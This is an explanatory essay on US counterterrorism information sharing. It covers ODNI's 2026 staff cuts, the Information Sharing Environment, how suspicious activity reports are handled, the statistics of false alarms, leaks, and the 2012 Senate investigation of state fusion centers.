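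Gabbard stepped down in June 2026, and President Trump made Bill Pulte acting director. In Pulte's first round of cuts, the office fired six staff and sent 45 back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Within days, the cuts had reached a key coordination function and the office had placed a senior official on leave (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent director, Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals, without saying how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

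The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor from New York, by 51 votes to 47. He took office in August and since October has also led the White House task force on AI. He wants to return ODNI to its "traditional" work, including coordinating what are now 18 intelligence agencies, and has disbanded a team Gabbard set up to declassify old files, as Palmer reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026), citing The New York Times. By early November he was asking some former staff to return. NBC News reported that he had so far focused on people on loan from other agencies whom his predecessors had sent back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

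ODNI's current size is hard to establish, because Gabbard's and Pulte's percentage cuts may be measured from different totals and Clayton is now rehiring. The office had about 2,000 people at the start of 2025. If both cuts took full effect, one after the other, several hundred remained at the end of July, which is about the number the Commission originally envisioned. NCTC has kept its legal mission and its place within ODNI. In August, the House committee called the center effective and urged Congress to keep it properly funded.

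People with no stake in Trump's quarrels with the intelligence agencies have made a serious case for a smaller office. Jamil Jaffer, a national security lawyer, told the House committee that ODNI should be "smaller, tighter, more focused on integration", and Hoffman agreed that it had outgrown its purpose. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, also wanted it streamlined. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed capping the staff at 650. A source told CBS News that the first people Pulte removed had no tasks or outdated ones. Trump's own reasons were partly political. According to Lynch in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (2026), he called the office "unnecessary and or too big" and said it employed people from the Biden and Obama years who should not be there.

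Opponents objected to how the administration made the cuts as well as to their size. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, warned Pulte against using a temporary appointment to make lasting personnel decisions, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* (2026). Warner also said that intelligence officers were terrified of showing Pulte information. If he was right, the person at the top can discourage sharing even when the rules and the computer systems allow it. The Republican-majority House committee noted concerns that the downsizing could damage oversight and integration as well as remove waste.

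Jaffer wanted ODNI to concentrate on budgets and integration, so his argument supports closing side projects much more than sending home the officers on loan who link ODNI to the agencies. Clayton's efforts to bring those officers back suggest that this part of the cuts went too far. Officers on loan know their own agency's files and the colleagues who can explain them. ODNI loses that knowledge when they leave, and an agency whose officers were just sent back may hesitate to lend them again.

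## How information is passed between agencies

Officers on loan connect only a few agencies in Washington. The 2004 Act ordered the president to create an Information Sharing Environment (ISE) covering federal agencies, states, cities, tribes and private companies. It was meant to connect the country's roughly 800,000 police officers, any of whom might notice something odd, with analysts who could tell what it meant.

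### The Information Sharing Environment

*Title 6—Domestic Security*, the part of the US Code that contains the provision, defines the ISE as "an approach that facilitates the sharing of terrorism and homeland security information." In practice, agencies mostly ran their own systems rather than sharing a single network. The ISE consisted of common standards and privacy rules for those systems, plus a program manager whose job was to get everyone to adopt them.

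The White House named John Russack, the Energy Department's intelligence director, program manager of the Information Sharing Environment in April 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Information Sharing Environment gains a leader* (2005). Two months later, President Bush placed the office under the Director of National Intelligence. The program manager could issue government-wide standards, settle disputes over access and report to Congress on which agencies were lagging, but did not run any of them.

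An information-sharing standard specifies what a record must contain and in what format, so that a computer in Ohio can read a report from Oregon. The standard for suspicious activity also marks the fields that can identify a person, such as an address or a license plate, because state laws differ on whether police may share them. Under ODNI's *ISE Privacy Guidelines*, which the Act required, agencies may share information about Americans through the ISE only if it concerns terrorism, homeland security or law enforcement, and they must correct errors they discover.

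In 2013 officials drew up a plan for sharing information with 16 objectives, and by late 2016 agencies had completed 13. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later examined the other three in *Counterterrorism* (2023). They were labels on data that let computers find it and control who can see it, digital credentials that work across agencies, and common rules for searching other agencies' systems. These were the hardest parts of the decentralized network the 9/11 Commission had wanted.

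The program manager resigned in 2017, and the president did not name a successor. ODNI divided the work among its other offices. Agencies ran some related projects, but nobody checked whether these advanced the three objectives. Amendments in 2019 and 2020 then made the post harder to fill, because they left the DNI responsible for appointing the program manager but barred the president from delegating responsibility for the ISE to the DNI. GAO asked Congress to fix the law, and asked the White House to fill the post and have the new manager assess progress. GAO's follow-up found that, as of August 2023, Congress had not changed the law, and the White House had rejected the request for assessments and had not responded about filling the post.

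Information sharing continued without a program manager, and officials at five of six fusion centers told GAO that it had improved since 2017. The sample is small, and GAO chose it partly on the advice of the centers' own association, but the responses suggest that daily sharing had come to depend more on working relationships than on the office that was supposed to oversee it.

### A suspicious activity report, step by step

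A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a written record of observed behavior that may point to preparation for terrorism or another crime. Police had long kept such records, usually in their own files, and passed them to the FBI by telephone, fax or email. In 2007 the federal government started the Nationwide SAR Initiative to handle them uniformly.

The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples* gives the example of a person who got inside the perimeter of a hydroelectric dam at 1:30 in the morning. An alarm alerted the guards, who watched him on camera photographing himself. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013) describes the route such a report would take.

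Guards who saw something suspicious would call the local police, who would look into it under their own procedures and write a report. The observer can also be a passer-by or a patrol officer. Officers learned what to look for from a 15-minute video. About 290,000 had seen it by February 2013, more than a year after the deadline for training all 800,000.

The police would send the report to the FBI or to their fusion center, a state or local office that pools and analyzes threat information. A trained analyst there compares it with a fixed list of behaviors, which had 16 categories in the 2009 standard. Some are crimes, such as breaking into a protected site or making a threat. Others, such as photographing a building or asking about its security, are usually innocent and require additional supporting facts. Another category, acquiring unusual expertise, might have covered the flight students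 in the Phoenix memo.

The intruder at the dam clearly fits the list. The analyst then has to judge from the circumstances whether he was likely preparing for terrorism or only showing off. The 2008 standard covered behavior that "may be indicative" of such planning, and the 2009 revision tightened this to "reasonably indicative". According to an ODNI memo on the revision (2009), analysts should not report activity protected by the First Amendment, such as a political speech or a religious service, without specific facts that point to a terrorism-related crime.

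If the report passes, the analyst enters it into a shared system that police and intelligence analysts across the country can search. For several years there were two such systems, eGuardian and Shared Spaces. The FBI's eGuardian sent a copy of every report to Guardian, the bureau's classified system for managing leads. With Shared Spaces, each fusion center kept its reports on its own server. Others could read but not copy them, and the center could delete them when its privacy policy required. Many centers preferred to keep that control. In November 2011 the Justice Department and the FBI believed that about 1,000 reports were in Shared Spaces but not in eGuardian. A year later the FBI still could not confirm that it had received 200 to 300 of them. In January 2014 the initiative made eGuardian its only system.

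An FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Force, which includes local police and officers from other federal agencies, then assesses the report and decides whether to open an investigation. The FBI wanted to make this decision itself and worried that fusion centers were dismissing reports too early. Three of the seven centers GAO visited sometimes did investigative work before passing a report on. The list was also narrower than the FBI's own guidelines and omitted, for example, the whereabouts of a known suspect. One center told GAO that its privacy policy kept it from giving the FBI any report that did not match the list.

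Finally, the FBI uses eGuardian to tell the sender whether it found a link to terrorism, found none or could not tell, and which field office is handling the matter. Every fusion center and police department GAO asked said that this feedback was important because it taught officers what to look for and showed them that someone read their reports. Yet staff at four of the seven centers did not know that the FBI provided it. Feedback also matters to the people reported, because analysts at other centers may go on treating the man at the dam as a possible terrorist unless they learn that the FBI has cleared him.

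### Why most alarms are false

Suppose police send in 100,000 reports, 10 of which concern real plots. Analysts sort them with a method that catches 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. They will flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged reports is real. The numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem.

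The ratio of real to false alarms is the ratio of real to innocent reports at the start, multiplied by the catch rate and divided by the rate of wrong flags:

real ÷ false = (10 ÷ 99,990) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.009

| Change, with everything else as before | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catch every real case | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
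| Collect twice as many reports, with no more real ones | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Check the flagged reports again, against independent information | 8 | 10 | 45% |

In a single round of sorting, reducing the rate of wrong flags does the most to improve the ratio of correct to wrong flags. That rate can fall tenfold or more, whereas the catch rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so perfecting it barely helps. Encouraging people to report everything makes the ratio worse unless it also brings in more real cases.

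A second check does even better, though it misses about one more real case. It works only if it uses different information, since two analysts reading the same vague report will tend to make the same mistake. This is the statistical argument for fusion. The warning from Abdulmutallab's father looked like many others, and so did the reports from Yemen about an unnamed Nigerian, but very few people would have matched both.

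A warning system can be useful even if few of its flags turn out to be real cases. If each flag took an investigator one day, 1,009 flags would take about four years of one person's work, which is little time for finding nine plots. None of the task force officials GAO interviewed thought the reports overloaded them with irrelevant information. But thorough investigations take much longer than a day, and about 1,000 innocent people would have come under suspicion.

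### Whether anyone measured results

The FBI does not systematically record which reports helped to stop an attack or led to an arrest or conviction, and it tracks investigations in a separate system that is not linked to the reports. Nobody can therefore put real numbers into this calculation. The initiative instead counted activity. GAO found that the number of reports in the shared systems rose from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. In the last two years of that period, the systems gained about 20,800 reports and the FBI opened 992 investigations based on such reports, or roughly one for every 21. Opening an investigation is only a decision to look further, so this ratio is weak evidence of how many suspicions were correct.

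DHS reviewed 3,044 reports to assess their quality and judged 69 percent of them useful or potentially useful to analysts. A report could qualify by matching the list of behaviors, or by containing a detailed description or enough information to identify a person or place. A well-written report could meet these criteria even if it described someone harmless, such as a tourist.

A few individual cases are the best evidence that the system can work. In July 2011, two Marines in Seattle reported that a driver had looked at their government license plate and then tried to run them off the road. Their report reached the state's fusion center and the local task force. The FBI already knew that the driver had recently been in contact with a man charged in a plot against a military facility in the city. This link made the traffic incident look much more serious, but when police arrested the driver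 that September, the charge was assaulting the Marines, not terrorism.

In 2013 GAO recommended that the initiative measure how the reports affected security, and the Justice Department agreed. In August 2017 FBI officials said they could connect reports with outcomes only by reviewing cases by hand, and that building an automatic link was not a priority. GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". Prevention is hard to measure because an attack that never happens leaves few traces, but the FBI could have followed a random sample of a few hundred reports by hand to get at least a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

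### Tear lines and overlapping portals

Information also has to travel from intelligence agencies to police and companies, and most of those readers have no security clearance. Agencies deal with this partly through tear lines. A tear line is the point in a secret report below which the text is written for readers with lower clearance or none. An invented report might read:

> SECRET. A member of the group's finance committee told an American officer in Istanbul on March 3 that two men will rent refrigerated trucks in Ohio and use them to enter a stadium on March 14.
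>
> (tear line)
>
> UNCLASSIFIED. Terrorists may try to use rented refrigerated trucks to enter stadiums in Ohio in mid-March. Stadium staff should check deliveries against the day's schedule and report any that are not on it.

The lower text keeps what a stadium manager needs and leaves out the informant, the city and the date of the conversation. It also makes the date of the attack vague, because if only four people knew the exact date, publishing it could get the informant killed. Without these details, the manager cannot tell whether the warning came from a trusted insider or a rumor.

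Writing for release means drafting a less classified version of a report, called a tear line, along with the secret one, instead of waiting for someone to ask for it. The 9/11 Commission had urged this practice, and the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive on tear lines in 2012. A tear line at the July 2001 threat briefing would have given the immigration service's representative a summary she could share, which she never received.

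Information that people can read may still be hard to find. GAO counted about 26 federal mechanisms for sharing terrorism information with states, cities and companies: eight offices, eleven committees or programs and seven computer systems. DHS posts its products on the Homeland Security Information Network, while the FBI uses its Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal. Each agency also posts some material on the other's portal. Fusion centers told GAO that they often received the same product through several channels. They also had trouble moving between the two portals, whose security rules did not allow a single login. The former program manager had helped resolve such problems.

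The fusion centers preferred duplicates to missing information, and given the record before 2001 they were probably right. But an analyst who receives the same rumor in three bulletins may mistake it for three separate confirmations. Separate logins carry the opposite risk, that a busy analyst will search only the most convenient system and miss information in the others.

### Leaks as a cost of wide access

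In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports. The State Department had put the cables on the Pentagon's secret-level network so that other agencies could read them, in keeping with the new emphasis on "need to share". Manning had a clearance and a legitimate login, and copied the files onto discs at work.

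The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from that network, so people with good reasons to read the cables also lost access. The Pentagon restricted copying to removable media. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency that handled classified information on computers to set up a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. He also created an office for safeguarding classified information and placed it under the ISE's program manager, who now had to both promote sharing and help limit it. In 2012 the national strategy for "information sharing", issued in 2007, was succeeded by one for "information sharing and safeguarding".

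These controls did not stop Jack Teixeira, a young airman who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He shared secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group, and they became public in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some people in his unit deliberately did not report all they knew. The Pentagon then ordered tighter tracking of who could enter secure rooms, the appointment of officers to account for top secret material, and a new office to deal with insider threats. It also told its agencies to plan for detecting electronic devices in secure rooms.

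Both cases show that wide access carries risks, but neither supports returning to the habits of 2001. Manning's job did not require a quarter of a million cables from embassies around the world, and Teixeira could keep the computers running without reading what was on them. The 9/11 Commission had wanted controls on particular pieces of data for this reason. Such controls depend on labeled data and reliable digital credentials, two of the three objectives that agencies had not completed when the program manager resigned. Better technology might not have been enough in Teixeira's case, though, because his colleagues noticed the warning signs but did not respond to them adequately.

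### The high-risk list

In January 2005, GAO added the sharing of homeland security information to its list of government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or in need of major reform. According to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2005), the subject was getting more attention, but the government still faced "formidable challenges" in getting information to the right people in time. The report called many aspects of this sharing "ineffective and fragmented", as quoted in Fox News' *Info Roadblocks Threaten Security* (2005).

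GAO took terrorism-related information sharing off its high-risk list in February 2017. An activity can leave the list if it has committed leaders, enough capacity, a plan, a way of monitoring progress and demonstrated progress. GAO had turned these criteria into nine tasks for information sharing, and Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, told the Senate that agencies had completed them all (Dodaro, 2017, *High-Risk Series*). He added that some risk remained and that the program manager and the agencies had to keep up their efforts. The program manager left the same year.

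One of the nine tasks required the government to show how far sharing had improved, or that it had "actions underway" to develop ways of measuring this, so it could complete the task without having measured anything. Dodaro cited metrics for particular programs, such as fusion centers, and a pilot project with DHS to measure sharing better. Three months earlier, GAO had still called for a way to measure the benefits to homeland security on its web page *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing*, including what the government was getting for the millions of dollars it was spending on fusion centers.

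The removal was reasonable by GAO's criteria, which are mainly about how well the government manages a problem. By 2017 the government had standards, privacy rules, a plan with most of its objectives complete, and a nationwide reporting system that had barely existed in 2005. GAO had not established whether warnings reached the right people sooner, or whether the system had prevented any attacks.

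## State fusion centers and the 2012 Senate investigation

Fusion centers connect the national reporting system to the police. A report on an intruder at a dam can pass through one on its way to the FBI, and a federal warning about stadiums can pass through one on its way to local officers. In October 2012, after a two-year investigation into what the government was getting for the money it spent on these centers, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. Its staff had read 13 months of the intelligence that DHS officers sent to Washington from the centers, and could not find a report that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

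### Who runs a fusion center

Some American police forces pooled threat information before 2001. In 1996, Los Angeles County set up a Terrorism Early Warning Group of police, firefighters and health officials. After the September 11 attacks, governors and police chiefs complained that federal agencies told them little about dangers in their own cities, and states began to open their own fusion centers. Federal grants helped them spread. GAO counted 58 centers in 2007, of which 43 were operating. By October 2012 there were 77, according to the reporter Maggie Clark.

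Congress gave DHS a formal role in fusion centers in 2007, in a law that carried out more of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The law defines a fusion center as a collaboration between two or more government agencies that pool their resources, expertise or information to deal with "criminal or terrorist activity". A center that spends most of its time on drug gangs and car thieves therefore fits the definition, even if it never works on a terrorism case.

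State and local agencies run the fusion centers, according to the Brennan Center, a law institute critical of the centers. The director is often a state police officer. The staff are mostly state and local police and civilian analysts, though some centers also include firefighters, prison officials or members of the National Guard. The FBI assigns staff to many of them. GAO found in 2007 that the centers ranged in size from three people to nearly 250.

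DHS lends centers intelligence officers from its Office of Intelligence and Analysis. It also arranges security clearances for some of the local staff and installs terminals for reading secret reports. DHS funds the centers indirectly, through homeland security grants that its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) awards to the states. Each state decides how much to pass on to its center, and states and cities pay for the rest.

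DHS had therefore put a good deal of money into the centers but had very little control over them. It could direct its own officer, but that officer worked in another agency's building, among people who answered to a governor or a police chief. If the center's director wanted help with a string of burglaries, DHS could hardly object.

A center helps local police by checking names against databases that a small department cannot search, writing bulletins on gangs or threats to officers, and assessing the risks to events such as a football game or a political convention. It also sends suspicious activity reports into the shared system and answers questions from federal agencies. The DHS officer turns some of what the center learns into intelligence reports for the whole intelligence community, and the Senate investigators concentrated on those reports.

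### Two men in a bass boat

A DHS Homeland Intelligence Report passes on a piece of raw information without fitting it into a wider analysis, much like the CIA cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi. In principle, these reports could bring a detail noticed by a county deputy to an NCTC analyst who knows what it means, which no federal agency does well.

One draft report described two men in a bass boat on a lake that straddles the Mexican border. Wildlife officers thought the men were acting oddly. The men avoided eye contact, their boat sat low in the water as if it carried cargo, and people did not normally fish in that spot. A DHS officer wrote this up as possible drug smuggling and sent the draft to the Reporting Branch at DHS headquarters.

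Staff there check whether a draft contains usable facts, whether it answers a question DHS has asked its officers to look into, and whether it handles the names of Americans properly. In 2009, after a public controversy over a DHS assessment of right-wing extremism, the department also began sending drafts to its lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties offices. Any of these reviewers can ask for changes or object to publication. If the draft passes review, the Reporting Branch publishes it on networks where analysts at other agencies can read it.

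DHS cancelled the draft report about the boat. One reviewer conceded that men in a boat where people rarely fish "MIGHT be an indicator of something abnormal", but thought this fell short of anything DHS should report. The reviewer added that the draft should never have passed three earlier reviews.

The wildlife officers had reason to mention the boat, since the Border Patrol could have sent someone to look at it that afternoon. But an analyst in Washington who reads about an unnamed boat weeks later can't search it or connect it with anything, and by then an author and several reviewers in the national system had spent time on the report.

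### What the investigators counted

The subcommittee's senior members were Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican who had started the inquiry. Their staff interviewed dozens of current and former officials, surveyed fusion centers nationwide and went through thousands of pages of financial records. For the central part of the study, they collected the 610 draft reports that DHS officers at fusion centers had filed from April 1, 2009 to April 30, 2010.

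| What the investigators found | Number or share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that DHS cancelled | 188 (31%) | 610 drafts filed |
| Cancelled drafts among those alleging a link to terrorism | More than 45% | All drafts alleging such a link |
| Drafts cancelled after reviewers raised privacy or civil liberties concerns | 40 (21%) | 188 cancelled drafts |
| Published reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 (24%) | 386 unclassified reports published |
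| Published reports that seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process | More than a quarter | The 94 reports connected to terrorism |
| Reports that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot | None | All the reporting reviewed |

Most of the unclassified reports that DHS published were about the smuggling of drugs, cash or people, and many only described an arrest. These reports could help a narcotics detective, but Congress had paid for the centers mainly to prevent terrorism.

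Drafts about terrorism were worse than the rest. If the 94 published reports are those left after reviewers cancelled 45 percent, officers had filed about 170 terrorism drafts and reviewers had cancelled about 77. Reviewers would then have cancelled only a little over a quarter of the other unclassified drafts. Stricter reviewing may explain some of the gap, since a false accusation of terrorism does more damage than an uninformative report on a drug arrest. But many of the terrorism drafts were based on very little evidence. An officer who learned that a man was on the watchlist could treat almost anything the man did as worth reporting.

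The 94 reports that DHS did publish were often of doubtful use. Most came out months after headquarters received them. Some repeated old news, and one closely resembled a press release the Justice Department had issued months earlier. The watchlist led DHS to duplicate the FBI's work. When a police officer stops a driver whose name is on it, the officer calls the Terrorist Screening Center, which alerts the FBI at once. A DHS officer at a fusion center might then write up the same stop, and the report would reach the intelligence community long after the people handling the case had heard about the stop by telephone.

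Duplicates can help when the first message doesn't get through, as happened with the CIA's message about Mihdhar's visa, but these arrived too late to serve as a backup.

### Why officers filed weak reports

DHS gave its intelligence officers about a week of training in reporting before sending them to the centers. Some had little experience of intelligence work. They had to decide what the government could lawfully record about Americans, which is a hard question even for a lawyer, and recognize what would be news to a Washington analyst with access to far more secret material. Headquarters was short of staff and relied heavily on contractors to edit the officers' reports.

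The department tracked how many reports its officers wrote but did not grade them on quality. Officers who repeatedly sent in useless or possibly illegal drafts faced no reprimand. A former senior reports officer who worked in the Reporting Branch from 2006 to 2010 told investigators that much of the material was "predominantly useless information".

An ambitious officer in this position had good reason to file a report on the boat. A published report added to the officer's total, and a cancelled one wasted only an hour or two of writing, so even a draft with one chance in ten of publication was worth sending. Reviewers then had to read all ten such drafts with equal care because they could not know in advance which one was good. An officer who spent a month checking a single lead would have looked idle by comparison.

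The reviewers had the opposite incentive. After the row over right-wing extremism, they could expect trouble for approving an improper report, but nobody got into trouble for delaying a draft. The reviewing offices also coordinated badly. A good report about an urgent threat would have waited in the same queue as the report about the boat.

The 9/11 Commission had complained that before 2001 officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. DHS gave its officers in the centers a reason to share by giving them credit for every report, but it gave no one a reason to care whether the reader learned something. This missing incentive is easier to fix than the lack of training, since a reader can mark a report as useful or useless in a few seconds, and a manager could then judge officers by those marks. But an officer might hold back a strange but important detail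 for fear of a bad mark, so the penalty for an honest mistake would have to be small.

DHS had also not settled how much each of the officers' duties mattered. They were supposed to help the center's director, explain federal intelligence to local police, pass requests back and forth, and report what they learned to Washington. Getting answers for local detectives might barely show up in the Senate's count, so an officer who excelled at it could look less productive than one who rewrote arrest reports.

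### Reports on books, sermons and bikers

Reviewers blocked 40 of the drafts over concerns about privacy or civil liberties. One draft described a Muslim community group's reading list, "Ten Book Recommendations for Every Muslim". The DHS officer had noticed that four of the authors appeared in a terrorism database. A reviewer replied that the First Amendment protected the books unless they contained plans for violence or other crimes, or advocated them. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* mentions other blocked drafts about American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting.

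The drafts also covered people who were not Muslim. One described a leaflet in which the Mongols, a motorcycle club with a long criminal record, advised its members on what to do if police stopped them. The leaflet told them to be polite and to have a designated driver if they were drinking. The reviewer found nothing illegal or even objectionable in it.

Some of these drafts deserve to be called bigoted or silly, but the mistake behind the reading list is a natural one for an intelligence officer. Analysts are supposed to look for links, and four names in a terrorism database are links. With no sign that anyone was planning anything, the officer relied on those links alone to treat a group's recommendation of lawful reading as suspicious.

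The department's review stopped these drafts from reaching other agencies. But DHS kept copies of cancelled drafts, in some cases for more than a year, and the people named in them had no way of finding out. The investigators concluded that DHS might have violated the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the records that federal agencies may hold on how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights.

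DHS could review only the reports written by its own officers, so it could not have cancelled a paper on the militia movement that Missouri's fusion center gave police in February 2009. Federal grants supported the center, but it issued the paper under the state's name. The paper said that militia members often supported third-party political candidates, and mentioned Ron Paul, Bob Barr and Chuck Baldwin, who had all run for president the year before. Missouri withdrew the paper after it leaked.

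### Money and a missing assessment

When the investigators asked DHS how much it had spent on fusion centers from 2003 to 2011, it could give only estimates, which ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. FEMA tracked grants by state and project type, and its records did not reliably show how much each center had received. The total therefore depended on which projects officials counted. The estimates did not include state and local spending.

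The investigators then examined what five centers had bought. San Diego's had spent about $75,000 on 55 flat-screen televisions. Officials there said they used the screens for calendars and for "open-source monitoring", which meant watching the news. Arizona spent about $33,500 on a sport utility vehicle that ended up with a fire department official in Flagstaff, who drove it home. In Ohio, money for the Cleveland area's center paid for laptops for the county medical examiner. Other purchases included hidden cameras and cell phone tracking devices, which are tools for following suspects rather than analyzing reports.

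These purchases show how weak the controls were, though none of the sums is large and five centers are too few to represent how all fusion centers spent their money. FEMA's rules allowed much of this spending, and its inspectors checked whether a state could account for its equipment rather than whether the equipment gave the center any new capabilities.

DHS had better information on that question than it admitted. In 2010, the office of the program manager for the Information Sharing Environment worked with DHS to assess the centers' basic abilities, such as whether they had procedures for receiving a federal warning and passing it to the right people. The assessors found widespread gaps, but DHS did not give the results to Congress. When the subcommittee asked for the assessment, officials first said it did not exist, then disputed whether they could share it, and eventually handed it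 over.

DHS assessed the centers itself in 2011 and again found gaps. It mainly checked whether each center had the right plans, policies and staff, which does not show whether the center had ever helped anyone stop an attack. Similarly, GAO later counted the government's plans for measuring information sharing as progress without having the measurements.

The Department of Homeland Security was unsure which fusion centers existed. It listed one in Wyoming, where state officials told the Senate investigators they had none, and one in Philadelphia, which the city had been planning since 2006 but had not opened.

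### The successes DHS claimed

The count of reports covered only 13 months, so a center might have made a major contribution in another year. The investigators also examined the four best-known cases from DHS's published list of success stories. These cases are stronger evidence than the count in one way, because DHS chose them itself and had every reason to choose good ones.

The most important case was the plot by Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver from Aurora, Colorado, who trained with al Qaeda and planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The investigation began when intelligence agencies intercepted emails between Zazi and an al Qaeda contact in Pakistan, and the FBI started following him. Analysts from Colorado's fusion center then gave useful help with the investigation, which had many leads and very little time. DHS officials credited fusion centers with helping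 to uncover the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), but the subcommittee's staff found that a state police force would have given the FBI the same kind of help anyway.

Zazi's chemical purchases are a better test of what the centers were for. That summer he and his associates bought large amounts of hydrogen peroxide and acetone, which can be used in homemade explosives, from beauty supply stores around Denver. When an employee at one store remarked on how much he was buying, he joked that he had a lot of girlfriends. A call to the police, followed by a check at the fusion center, might have exposed the plot weeks earlier without any intercepted email. Instead, the FBI traced the purchases after it already knew about him. The center is hardly to blame, since nobody called, but its part in the case gives no evidence that local observation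 could find a terrorist whom federal agencies had missed.

Two of the other stories concerned Faisal Shahzad, who left a car bomb in Times Square on May 1, 2010. A street vendor noticed smoke coming from the car, and police traced Shahzad through its previous owner. New York's center passed on a tip from an employee of the AAA motoring club who remembered a call from him, but he was already under arrest. Florida's center sent in information about possible associates, which did not help catch him. The last story concerned Schaeffer Cox, an Alaskan militia leader whom the FBI had begun investigating without the state's fusion center.

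In each of these cases, a center joined an investigation that was already under way, which was less than DHS had claimed. Such help still has value, and it may be most of what a state office can reasonably contribute to a terrorism case.

The investigators also found that one center had raised a false alarm. In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district in Illinois. The state's fusion center saw that someone in Russia had logged in to the district's control system some months earlier, and reported that a hacker had destroyed the pump. DHS's intelligence office repeated the story to a wider audience. The FBI and DHS's own computer specialists soon established that the login belonged to a contractor who was on holiday in Russia and had connected because the district asked for his help, which had nothing to do with the pump. His username was in the login records, but nobody had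 called him before the center reported a hack.

This was a full example of fusion, in which the center combined a foreign login and a broken pump, reported by different sources, to reach a conclusion that neither fact supported alone. The conclusion was wrong. Matches found this way need to be checked, and checking this one would have taken one telephone call. DHS's intelligence office did not correct its report. An official there told the investigators that the report had done what it was supposed to do, which was to generate interest.

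### How DHS and the centers' supporters replied

DHS rejected the findings the day they appeared. Its spokesman, Matthew Chandler, called them "out of date, inaccurate and misleading" in a statement quoted in The Columbia Chronicle's *Senate investigation finds anti-terrorism hubs fail to protect privacy*. He complained that the investigators had relied on limited data from two to three years before. The department also said the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence and misunderstood its role in supporting offices that belonged to the states. According to Security Magazine, it thought they had focused too much on the reports sent to Washington and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials.

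State officials agreed with DHS. Thomas MacLellan, who directed homeland security work at the National Governors Association, told Clark that the findings used old information and did not tell the whole story. Peter King, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, called them too sweeping in the committee's *Chairman King Statement on Fusion Center Report from Senate Subcommittee*. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate also denounced its work and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

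King said that he shared the view of Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, the senators who led that parent committee. Collins was much friendlier to the investigators than this suggests. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*, she called the work an "important contribution" to improving the centers and asked DHS for clearer budgets, better performance measures and proper training for analysts. The investigators had asked for much the same. They wanted Congress to decide the purpose of federal support and DHS to connect its grants to results, but had not proposed closing the centers.

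The complaint about old data is partly fair. The sample ended 29 months before the subcommittee published its report, and it began in the same spring as the dispute that led DHS to tighten its reviews. Delays in particular may have been at their worst in those months. But only DHS held the later drafts. If its officers had improved, the department could have shown this by making the same counts for 2011, which would have been much more persuasive than a spokesman's assurance. The complaint also doesn't apply to the success stories, which the investigators took from DHS's own list.

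*Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (Government Executive, 2012) quotes a defender of the centers as saying that the investigators had no "valid baseline". This is the best methodological objection. Most raw intelligence leads to nothing, whatever its source, and a cancellation rate of 31 percent means little without the rate for comparable reports from the FBI or DHS's border agencies. A high rate might even reflect careful review. But the finding that officers duplicated press releases and reported on reading lists holds without a baseline, because those drafts would have been poor in any agency.

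The same defender said that in the past year the centers had helped produce about 25,000 fully vetted suspicious activity reports and train 250,000 officers to write them. These reports took a different route from the drafts the Senate counted, so he was right that the investigators had left out a large part of the centers' work. But his figures are too high for a single year and were probably running totals, since by GAO's count the shared systems had gained only about 20,800 reports in the previous two years. He was also measuring volume, a habit the investigators had criticized.

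He also argued that it was no longer realistic for the centers to work only on terrorism. He compared them to Interstate 95, which the government built to run from Maine to Florida, knowing that local drivers would use it for short trips. The comparison fits the centers' daily work well. An analyst who helps with burglaries gets to know the detectives who may one day call about a bomb, and no state could justify paying a full staff to wait for terrorists. But the investigators were asking whether the centers could get intelligence to Washington when it mattered, and frequent local use does not show that they could.

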